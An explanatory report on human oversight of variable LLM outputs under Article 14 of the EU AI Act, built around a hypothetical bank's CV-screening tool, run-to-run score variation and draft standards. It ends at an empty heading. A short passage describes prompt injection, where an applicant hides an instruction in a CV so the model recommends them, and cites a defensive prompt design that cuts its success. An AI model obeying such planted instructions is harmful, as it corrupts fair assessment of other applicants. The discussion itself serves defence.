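# Human oversight of variable language-model outputs under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

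## The system, the people and the points where they can step in

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and step in when something goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation names the people who do it, trains them and gives them enough control to act. The EU's 2024 AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because of their purpose, such as those used to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* entry, those people must be able to interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and stop the system, among other things.

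Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not fit this scheme well. Because of the way they generate text, the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and a person can do very little while an output is being generated.

### How a language model writes

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program that learned its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space (Raschka, *Next-token prediction*). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

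The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, so in the toy example "the" would come up about one time in three. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A run is one pass from input to finished output, and it ends when the software picks a special end marker or the text reaches a set length. Since each token depends on all the tokens before it, one different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the text. This is one of several reasons why identical inputs give different outputs.

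The input text is called the prompt. In a business tool, it usually combines a system prompt, which a developer writes once and the software places before every request, with the material of the individual case. The model receives both as one string of tokens, and nothing in the basic mechanism separates instructions from material to be assessed. A job applicant can therefore hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to recommend them, and the model may follow it.

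How often hidden requests in a CV succeed depends heavily on the software around the model. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested CV screening with four models and found that clearly separating rules, user permissions and CV text in the prompt could cut the success rate of these requests from about 96% to below 6%. This change was made to the system, which Article 14 regulates, while the models stayed the same.

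The European Commission's *Article 3* entry defines general-purpose AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. An AI system is a machine-based system that takes input and generates predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence the world outside it. The same model can therefore be part of both an email-polishing tool and a high-risk recruitment system. In the CV screener design that Roy and colleagues describe, the LLM is one of five parts. The others are document intake, controls over who may instruct the model, the record of each assessment, and the review and action that follow.

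### An invented bank and its CV screener

A hypothetical bank wants to hire a credit analyst and receives several hundred applications. Its HR department uses a tool that sends each CV to an LLM running on the LLM developer's servers. The LLM returns a score from 0 to 100 with a short written justification, and the tool shortlists everyone who scores 65 or above.

The set-up follows the recruitment pipeline in Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which academic researchers wrote together with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their pipeline has five stages:

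1. Parsing extracts structured information, such as employers, dates and degrees, from the CV and the job description.
2. Representation turns that information into lists of numbers that a computer can compare.
3. Scoring measures how well the applicant matches the job.
4. Short-listing ranks the applicants by score and picks out the best.
5. A human recruiter makes the final decision.

A single call to an LLM can cover several of these stages at once. In the invented bank, conventional software does the parsing, one LLM run replaces the second and third stages, and a line of code compares the score with 65. Merging stages is convenient, but an engineer can no longer inspect the result of each stage before the next begins. Only the CV going in and the score coming out can be inspected, and Punzi and colleagues warn that this makes it much harder to assess whether the system conforms to the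 Act.

The fifth stage also gives less protection than it seems to, because the recruiter decides only about the people on the shortlist. For an applicant who scores 63, the comparison with 65 is the final decision unless somebody reviews the CVs below the line. This is part of why human discretion at the end does not take such a tool out of the high-risk class. One example in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance is a tool that scores and ranks CVs for recruiters who remain free to override it. The Commission still treats it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt.

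The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Here the provider is the bank, whose software team built the screening tool. The company that developed the LLM is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, so it has different duties. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Punzi and colleagues give this role to the HR department, but the department here is part of the bank, so the bank is both provider and deployer.

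The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to oversight, here a senior recruiter. Gaube and colleagues separate the people who do a task with an AI tool from the people who oversee the task. In their hospital example, emergency clinicians and radiologists use a tool that flags possible bleeding on head scans, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. A small HR department may well have one person doing both jobs, who then has to check each recommendation while also needing to get through all the applications.

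The last party is the applicant, who is the affected person. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that the Act mentions affected persons but does not include them among its defined actors, such as providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The applicant can ask the deployer to explain a decision but has no control over the system. Punzi and colleagues describe how information decreases between the model's developer and the applicant. The developer owes the bank only high-level documentation and reserves the detailed version for public authorities. The bank passes instructions for use to the HR department, which sees the tool's output, and the applicant is told the result.

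### Following one CV

Punzi and colleagues would ask a provider, among other things, whether oversight happens after each critical step in the pipeline or only at the end. The bank's tool has four points at which a person could change what happens to a given CV.

The earliest point where people can step in is before the CV arrives. Somebody at the bank chose the model, wrote the system prompt, decided that the answer should be a number, and set the interview threshold at 65. They also fixed the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable next token. These choices apply to every applicant, and they can matter more than anything a reviewer does later. Roy and colleagues asked each of their four models both for a score and for a plain recommendation to shortlist or reject, then looked for the score that best separated the two recommendations. It was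 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A threshold of 65 would therefore be strict for MiniMax-M3 and lenient for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and if the bank switched models but kept the threshold, different people would get interviews.

The form of answer the bank asks for has a similar effect. In the same tests, MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's CV an average score of 72.0. When the researchers removed evidence of three required qualifications, the average fell to 59.5, but the model still recommended shortlisting the CV every time. The weakened CV therefore fails under the bank's rule, though it would have passed if the bank had asked for a yes or no.

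The overseer can next step in during generation, but there is little time to do so. When two OpenAI models assessed CVs in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), the median call took about 7 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol and about 10 with GPT-6 Luna. In that time, an overseer would have to read a half-written answer, compare it with the CV and reach a judgment. The half-written answer is also poor evidence. If the score comes at the end, the overseer cannot see it yet, and if it comes at the start, it is complete after a token or two, before the overseer can object. The overseer also cannot look ahead, because the next token cannot exist until the program has chosen the current one (Raschka, *Autoregressive text generation*).

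Even a well-timed interruption does little for the applicant, because it leaves an unfinished text and no better score. For these reasons, software usually stops the run, through a length limit or an automatic filter, and the human involvement came earlier, when someone configured the limit. A person has more time to stop a batch. The two OpenAI models took two to three hours to process a thousand CVs, long enough for an overseer to notice that something is wrong and halt the rest. An overseer has still more opportunity to step in when a system takes a series of actions with model runs in between.

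The next point is review, after the system produces a score and before anyone acts on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, regards this as the most consequential place for a human. Its report on automated decision-making describes real-time oversight as the "critical window" for stepping in before an output takes effect (EDPS, 2025). For a CV screener, that window runs from the moment the score arrives until the rejection letter goes out, so "real-time" does not mean that someone must watch the model generate its output. The bank decides how long the window lasts. It can send letters within a minute or hold them for a week while a recruiter reads the CVs that scored between 55 and 65. It also decides what the overseer sees. If the screen shows only the shortlist, the overseer never reviews the applicant who scored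 63, however much time there is.

The last chance to step in comes after the decision has taken effect. By then the applicant has received a rejection, and the interviews may be over. The bank can reopen the application or offer a late interview, but it may have filled the post, and the applicant may have accepted a worse job elsewhere. Correction at this stage helps future applicants more than this one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. If the bank found that its tool kept marking down applicants with foreign degrees, it would change the prompt, the model or the threshold, and the change would apply from the next CV onwards.

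### Why checking is hard

Suppose the overseer does see the 63, finds it odd, and runs the same CV through the tool again, and the score is now 67. Repeating a calculation is a sensible way to find out what went wrong in a spreadsheet, but running an LLM again samples a new output, which may not show what happened in the first run. Neither the 67 nor a second 63 would prove whether the original score was sound.

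Gaps of this size are common. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 CVs seven times each with nothing changed between runs, using a formula that combined the model's answers to seven questions about each CV. The standard deviation of a CV's score was 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 4.1 for GPT-6 Luna. If scores follow a bell curve, an applicant whose average is 63 would reach the bank's threshold in about three out of ten runs with GPT-6 Luna and in fewer than one in ten with GPT-6.1 Sol. The overseer cannot tell from one score whether the rejected applicant just had an unlucky run.

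The other difficulty is that the overseer sees only the finished text, not the process that made it. The text contains the tokens the software chose but not the alternatives or how close they came, so a score that was barely more likely than the alternatives looks the same as one that was nearly certain. Some tools could display the probabilities, but these would not show a recruiter which line of the CV affected the score. With a closed model, whose developer keeps its code and training data private, the bank's own engineers may be unable to find out either.

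A recruiter will naturally read the written justification, but it is not a reliable way around this, because the model produces it token by token like the rest of its output. If the score comes first, the model generates the justification from text that already contains the score, so it may read as a good defence of whatever number came up. Asking for the reasons first changes the order but doesn't guarantee that they are right. Roy and colleagues found frequent mismatches between the models' decisions and the reasons offered for them. They also removed some of the required qualifications from CVs and asked the models to mark which qualifications each CV documented. The models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the removals.

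A recruiter who reads only the output could not notice the misses. Comparing the output with the CV is a better check because the CV shows whether the applicant has the degree or the three years of experience mentioned in the justification. This takes longer than reading a score, and the bank bought the tool to save that time.

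## What Article 14 requires and from whom

Article 14 and a few related provisions determine whether the bank must give its recruiter the time and tools to compare scores with CVs. None of them binds the bank yet, because the rules for recruitment systems start to apply on 2 December 2027. Most of Article 14 concerns the design of the system, so it applies to the provider. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose suitable people and support them.

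### The text, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the law also regulates the recruiter's screen.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a CV screener, the obvious risk is discrimination. The provider must consider both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a department using a tool tuned for credit analysts to screen branch managers. Oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists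 those requirements, which range from risk management and data governance to accuracy and cybersecurity. Having a recruiter review the output therefore does not excuse an inaccurate model.

Under paragraph 3, the provider can arrange oversight in either or both of two ways. It can build a measure into the system before release, for example a screen that shows the CV beside the score, or a hold on rejection letters. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a recruiter reads every CV that scored between 55 and 65. The measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

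Paragraph 4, the part of the article that matters most for an LLM, lists five things the overseer must be able to do.

Paragraph 5 covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. No other part of Article 14 requires a person to confirm an output before anyone uses it. The bank would not break a rule of this kind if it rejected an applicant whose CV nobody had opened, although the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has its own test for such decisions.

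Recital 73 explains what the legislators had in mind, including built-in constraints that the system cannot override and mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to step in. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves. For an LLM, an instruction in the system prompt is a poor candidate for a built-in constraint, since a hidden sentence in a CV can lead the model to depart from it. Code outside the model that blocks every rejection letter until a recruiter releases it is a much better candidate. The mechanism that guides the overseer could be as simple as a flag on every score close to 65.

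### Five abilities, applied to a score of 63

Under point (a) of paragraph 4, the overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to watch for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The recruiter needs to know that the same CV can score 63 in one run and 67 in the next, and that the model can overlook a missing degree. This does not require knowing how a neural network works.

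Monitoring also requires looking at more than individual scores. If the LLM's developer updates the model and the average score falls by five points overnight, each score still looks ordinary, and only someone who sees the figures for the whole batch can notice the drop. When a system's outputs vary, the overseer has to know their normal spread to recognise an unexpected result.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The overseer must be able to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions, as the CV screener does. Point (b) requires only this awareness, and a recruiter can be fully aware of automation bias and still approve every score without checking it.

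Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". To interpret the bank's tool correctly, the overseer first needs to know that a 63 is one of several scores the CV could have received, and not a 63% chance that the applicant would do well in the job. The provider can explain this in a manual, but it cannot easily give a reliable account of why the model produced 63 and not 70. The word "available" suggests that the law does not require tools that do not yet exist. Article 86 separately covers an applicant's right to an explanation.

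Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter could read an unusual CV without running the tool. If the tool has already given a score of 63, the recruiter could ignore the score (disregard), shortlist the applicant anyway (override) or withdraw the rejection after the letter has gone out (reverse).

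The software must support each of these. The code that compares scores with 65 must allow a human decision to replace its result, and the recruiter must be able to find the applicants who scored below 65. If the tool emails rejections within a minute, reversing the decision is usually the only option left.

Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the CV screener, in practice, this means being able to halt a batch. A safe state would then mean, at least, that no applicant with an unscored CV receives a rejection and that the bank can tell which CVs are unscored.

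### What the qualifiers soften

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" limits these duties. It appears in the opening words of paragraph 4, so it applies to all five abilities. A provider could argue, for example, that a control for interrupting one short run would be pointless when the recruiter can already stop the batch. It would be much harder to argue that a recruiter has no need to override a score, because an override control takes little work to build and the stakes for the applicant are high.

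The phrase "when technically feasible" appears only in paragraph 3(a), which covers measures that the provider builds into the system. If a measure cannot be built in, the provider can still use paragraph 3(b) to specify a measure for the deployer to take. For example, if the bank's engineers cannot make the tool show which line of a CV lowered the score, they can still write in the instructions that a recruiter must check the stated reasons against the CV before relying on them.

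Neither phrase appears in paragraph 1, which requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A provider could take every feasible and proportionate measure and still have a system that nobody can oversee effectively. On a strict reading of paragraph 1, that system fails, and the provider should not put it on the market for that purpose. On a looser reading, paragraph 4 defines "effectively", so its qualifiers apply to paragraph 1 too. The strict reading better fits the stated purpose of preventing harm, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question, and no case can reach it on this point before the rules apply.

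### The provider enables, the deployer staffs

The hypothetical bank has both sets of duties because it built its own tool. The two sets would be easier to tell apart if the bank had bought the tool from a software company.

The software company would then be the provider. Article 16 makes it responsible for ensuring that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* entry, the system must also be transparent enough for deployers to understand its outputs and use them appropriately, and must come with clear and comprehensive instructions. The instructions must describe the oversight measures and the system's level of accuracy. A recruiter should be able to find out from them how much scores vary between runs, although Article 13 does not explicitly require that figure.

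The bank would be the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* entry sets out its main duties. It must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the instructions, and it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A junior recruiter who needs a manager's signature for each departure from the score has very little authority. Support presumably includes time, though the Act sets no minimum time for each CV. *Article 26* also lets the bank organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated.

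Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to keep monitoring the system on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The bank might have to do this with its CV screener if it finds in its own figures that applicants with foreign degrees score lower for no good reason.

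Because duties are split between provider and deployer, one organisation can arguably do its part and the oversight can still be ineffective. A software company can supply a good override function to a bank that gives one recruiter an afternoon to review 600 CVs. A bank can also assign an experienced, well-rested recruiter to a screen that hides every candidate who scores below 65. Article 14 also places no duty on the company that trained the underlying LLM, so the tool's provider must design oversight for a model it often cannot inspect.

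### Consistent accuracy, not identical outputs

Article 14 neither mentions nor requires reproducible outputs, and none of the five abilities depends on them. The recruiter can override a score of 63 whether or not the next run would give 63 again. The Act's logging rules are about recording events, which is different from being able to reproduce an output.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring repeatable outputs. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This consistency applies to the level of performance, so a screener that judges 90% of CVs correctly in March and again in September is consistent even if individual scores change. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or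 its surroundings. "Inconsistencies" could be read to include different scores for the same CV, but the sentence is about keeping a system working when something goes wrong, so it only weakly supports a duty of repeatability.

Variation still matters under Article 15 because it limits accuracy. Suppose an applicant reaches the threshold in a share *p* of runs, and either an interview or a rejection is the correct outcome. A single run is wrong with probability *p* if the applicant should be rejected and 1 − *p* if they should be interviewed, so the error rate for this applicant is at least the smaller of the two.

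For the applicant who averages 63 and passes in about three GPT-6 Luna runs out of ten, the tool is therefore wrong at least about 30% of the time. For an applicant who averages 50, *p* is close to zero and the variation does no harm. A provider who reports only overall accuracy can hide the high error rate for applicants near the pass mark, because they may be a small part of the total.

A tool that gives the same CV a score of 63 every time may still be wrong, so a provider does not meet Article 15 just by removing all variation.

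### Does oversight have to work, or only be possible?

Lawyers and auditors can read Article 14 in two ways, and the choice affects what the bank would have to prove. One reading starts from paragraph 4, which requires the provider to enable the overseer. On this reading, the bank has met the requirement if it has built the override function, explained automation bias and written a good manual, because what a particular recruiter then does is beyond its control. The other reading starts from the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 and the aim of reducing risk in paragraph 2. On this reading, if recruiters miss most of the wrong scores, people cannot oversee the tool effectively, however good the manual is.

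Langer and colleagues describe two ways of testing compliance that correspond roughly to these readings. One is a checklist, in which an auditor turns Article 14 into items to tick off. The items might include whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether a stop button exists. The bank could probably satisfy such a list within a week. Langer and colleagues object that an organisation can satisfy a checklist without reducing any risk. They also point out that one could keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

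In an empirical test, people who oversee the system work with it for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when they should and override correctly. The bank could give its recruiters 200 scored CVs, 20 of them with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many wrong scores they catch and how many sound scores they make worse. If the system uses an LLM, the bank would have to show every recruiter the same stored outputs, because live runs would give different recruiters different scores for the same CV and their results would not be comparable.

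Such a test produces real evidence, but it is hard to run well. Langer and colleagues note that it requires people trained in running user studies, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that one study is often too little for a reliable conclusion. They also note that it is unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. This is a serious problem for LLM tools, where a new model can replace the old one several times a year. Some goals cannot be tested this way at all. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so there may be no agreed standard for judging the recruiter's decisions.

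As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. That seems right for a manual or a stop button, which an auditor can inspect, but too weak for the central question of whether recruiters notice wrong scores. Whether people can oversee the system effectively is a factual question about people, and a list of features cannot answer it. However, the text does not support requiring every overseer to catch every error. A reasonable middle position is that the provider should have some evidence that trained people, working under realistic conditions, catch a useful share of the errors.

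Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation could claim afterwards that whatever it did was the best possible option. The danger is greater for recruitment tools because the Act lets their providers do the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. The lack of standards may also lead small companies to avoid useful systems because they cannot tell whether they comply.

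### When an LLM system is high-risk

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess that product. Alternatively, its use can appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include education, employment and law enforcement. Recruitment is in point 4(a).

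An LLM can do many things, so its intended purpose depends heavily on how the provider describes it. If a company presents an assistant as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission would treat the high-risk uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Forbidding CV screening in the terms of service would not exclude that use if the company's advertisements show the assistant ranking applicants.

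The customer can also take on a provider's duties, including the duty to design oversight, by giving a system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, this can happen if an assistant's provider has properly excluded recruitment but the bank's HR department uses it to score applicants anyway. HR staff who paste CVs into a chat window are unlikely to realise that doing so could give the bank these duties.

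According to the European Commission's draft, a CV screener remains high-risk even if a recruiter has the final say, because classification depends only on the system's purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also be a reason to classify a system as not high-risk.

There is one exception, in Article 6(3), for systems whose use appears in Annex III but which do not materially influence decisions. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of these things:

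1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
4. It prepares for an assessment without making one, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

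A person's role can help show that a system fits one of these descriptions, but adding a reviewer to a system that fits none of them does not make it fit. In its draft, the Commission also asks for all four to be read narrowly.

The exception does not cover the bank's screener. Scoring involves a value judgement, so it is more than a narrow procedural task. Evaluating a specific applicant is also more than a preparatory task. And the exception is never open to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as likely performance at work. Scoring job applicants closely fits that definition.

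The bank also could not avoid these requirements by splitting the tool into a parser, a scorer and a threshold and claiming that each is harmless. The Commission would assess the parts together if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, and it applies the same principle to agents that act through linked steps.

Small differences in what an LLM does can still determine whether it is high-risk. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If the tool works out the necessary qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because it then helps to decide who can apply successfully. In another example, a background-check tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but employers may push the "high risk" applicants down the list or drop them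 before that review. The Commission regards this as material influence on the outcome, and the bank's applicant with 63 points is in much the same situation.

### Dates and missing guidance

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to the bank's screener from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

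Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Under a transitional rule described in the European Commission's draft, the Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which the draft still gives as 2 August 2026, from the original timetable. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, doing so could bring a private company's older LLM tool under the Act.

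The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are still a draft. The consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it had not announced one by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, though market surveillance authorities are likely to follow them.

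Guidelines on the requirements would help the bank more, because they could explain what "effectively" and "proportionate" mean in Article 14. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and now also on Article 26. In a list reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers during 2026. Neither set had appeared by early December.

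The Commission did publish a draft template in November for the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain deployers examine how a system could affect people's rights before they use it. Feedback is open until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and users of certain financial systems, so the bank would need an assessment for an AI system that scores its customers' creditworthiness, but not for the CV screener.

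### The draft standards

A standard could settle much of the argument about checklists and tests. If a provider follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the matching requirements of the Act. In October 2026, the European Parliament counted one such standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

The draft European standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published it on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October. A working group of the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is responsible for it. DIN sells the text but shows the table of contents for free, and the headings follow Article 14 closely.

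| Part of Article 14 | Matching headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|
| Measures in proportion to risk (paragraph 3) | Risk-management integration; human oversight measure categories |
| Measures for the deployer (paragraph 3(b)) | Specification of deployer-implemented oversight measures |
| Automation bias (paragraph 4(b)) | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Interpreting outputs (paragraph 4(c)) | Output interpretation support; training material |
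| Disregard, override, reverse (paragraph 4(d)) | A separate heading for each of the three |
| Stopping in a safe state (paragraph 4(e)) | Safe state transition |
| Remote biometric identification (paragraph 5) | Review process, reviewer independence and reviewer competency, among others |

The contents list in DIN's preview also names three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If these terms have their ordinary meaning, the bank could use all three by checking a sample of last month's rejections, flagging scores near 65, and watching the batch as it runs.

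Two other headings, "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", bear directly on LLMs. The second describes the situation of a recruiter facing a seven-second run. The drafters evidently expected cases in which nobody can intervene while a system is working, but the heading does not specify what a provider must do about them. Another heading, "Testing for automation bias", suggests that the standard will involve more than mentioning the bias in training, but does not specify who runs the test or what counts as passing.

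ISO/IEC 42105 is a separate international project on human oversight. Langer and colleagues listed it in 2025 as a committee draft, which means national standards bodies were still commenting on the text. Once finished, it would give the bank a presumption of conformity only if the European standards bodies adopted it and the EU published it as a harmonised standard.

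## Why the same prompt gives different outputs and how this changes decisions

When the bank's tool gives the same CV a 63 and then a 67, the difference can come from random sampling, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, or a change of model version. The bank's settings affect the sampling, but the bank has little control over rounding and version changes, which mostly happen on the LLM developer's servers.

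### Sampling and temperature

Before each token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and do not add up to 1, so the software converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the version that includes temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

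Suppose the model is about to write a score and only two tokens are plausible, "63" with a logit of 2 and "67" with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, the probability of "63" is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. At temperature 0.5, dividing the logits by the temperature doubles them, so the gap grows from 1 to 2 and the probability rises to 88%. At temperature 2, it falls to 62%. "63" remains more probable at every temperature, but the software picks "67" more often as the temperature rises.

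The software picks each token using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose numbers look random but depend entirely on a starting value, the seed. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the generator's next number. At temperature 1, any number below 0.73 gives "63". With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the software would pick the same tokens every time.

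At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software always picks the most probable token instead. This is called greedy decoding, and it involves no random draw.

Sampling often accounts for much of the variation, but usually not all of it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLMs grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each, at temperature 0.7. A comparison with temperature 0 showed that sampling caused 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the model. Only one model gave fully repeatable scores at temperature 0.

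The bank may not be able to choose the temperature. Ul Haq and colleagues had to leave it at the default for both OpenAI models, which accept other values only when their reasoning mode is off. The interface also offered no way to set a seed.

### Rounding and the other users of the server

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can give different texts, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,250 + 4 makes 1,254, which rounds back to 1,250, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,250 + 8 makes 1,258, which rounds to 1,260.

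An LLM performs a huge number of additions for each token. The order of these additions depends on how the software divides the work within the processor, which depends on how many requests it handles at once. Servers group requests from different users into batches to save time, so the logits for an applicant's CV can change slightly because more people are using the same service.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies these changes in batch size as the main reason LLM services give varying results at temperature 0. When the company repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit. They changed only when the batch size did. This counts against the explanation engineers had often given, that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order.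 A server that receives the same set of requests will therefore produce the same outputs, but the recruiter controls only one of those requests.

Most of these rounding differences are harmless. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran exam questions 50 times each on small open models while varying the other requests in the batch. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The larger variations occurred for tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. When a token is almost certain, a small change in its logit barely changes its probability.

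If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, rounding can swap their order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". In one run "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, while in the next "butter" is slightly ahead. Greedy decoding then picks "butter" instead of "eggs", and the model generates the rest of the output from a different text.

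Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the new routines, and 42 seconds with an improved version of them.

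Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference did no harm. But rounding can also change whether an answer is correct. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this for four open models on mathematics and programming problems. The tests used greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, combining two types of processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens.

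The competition has only 30 problems, so three changed answers can move the accuracy by ten points. But the two models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. A long chain of reasoning contains more near-ties, and the text can change direction at each one. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on this test and nearly disappeared on the others, but they take twice as much memory as 16-bit numbers. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

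### Deterministic serving in 2026

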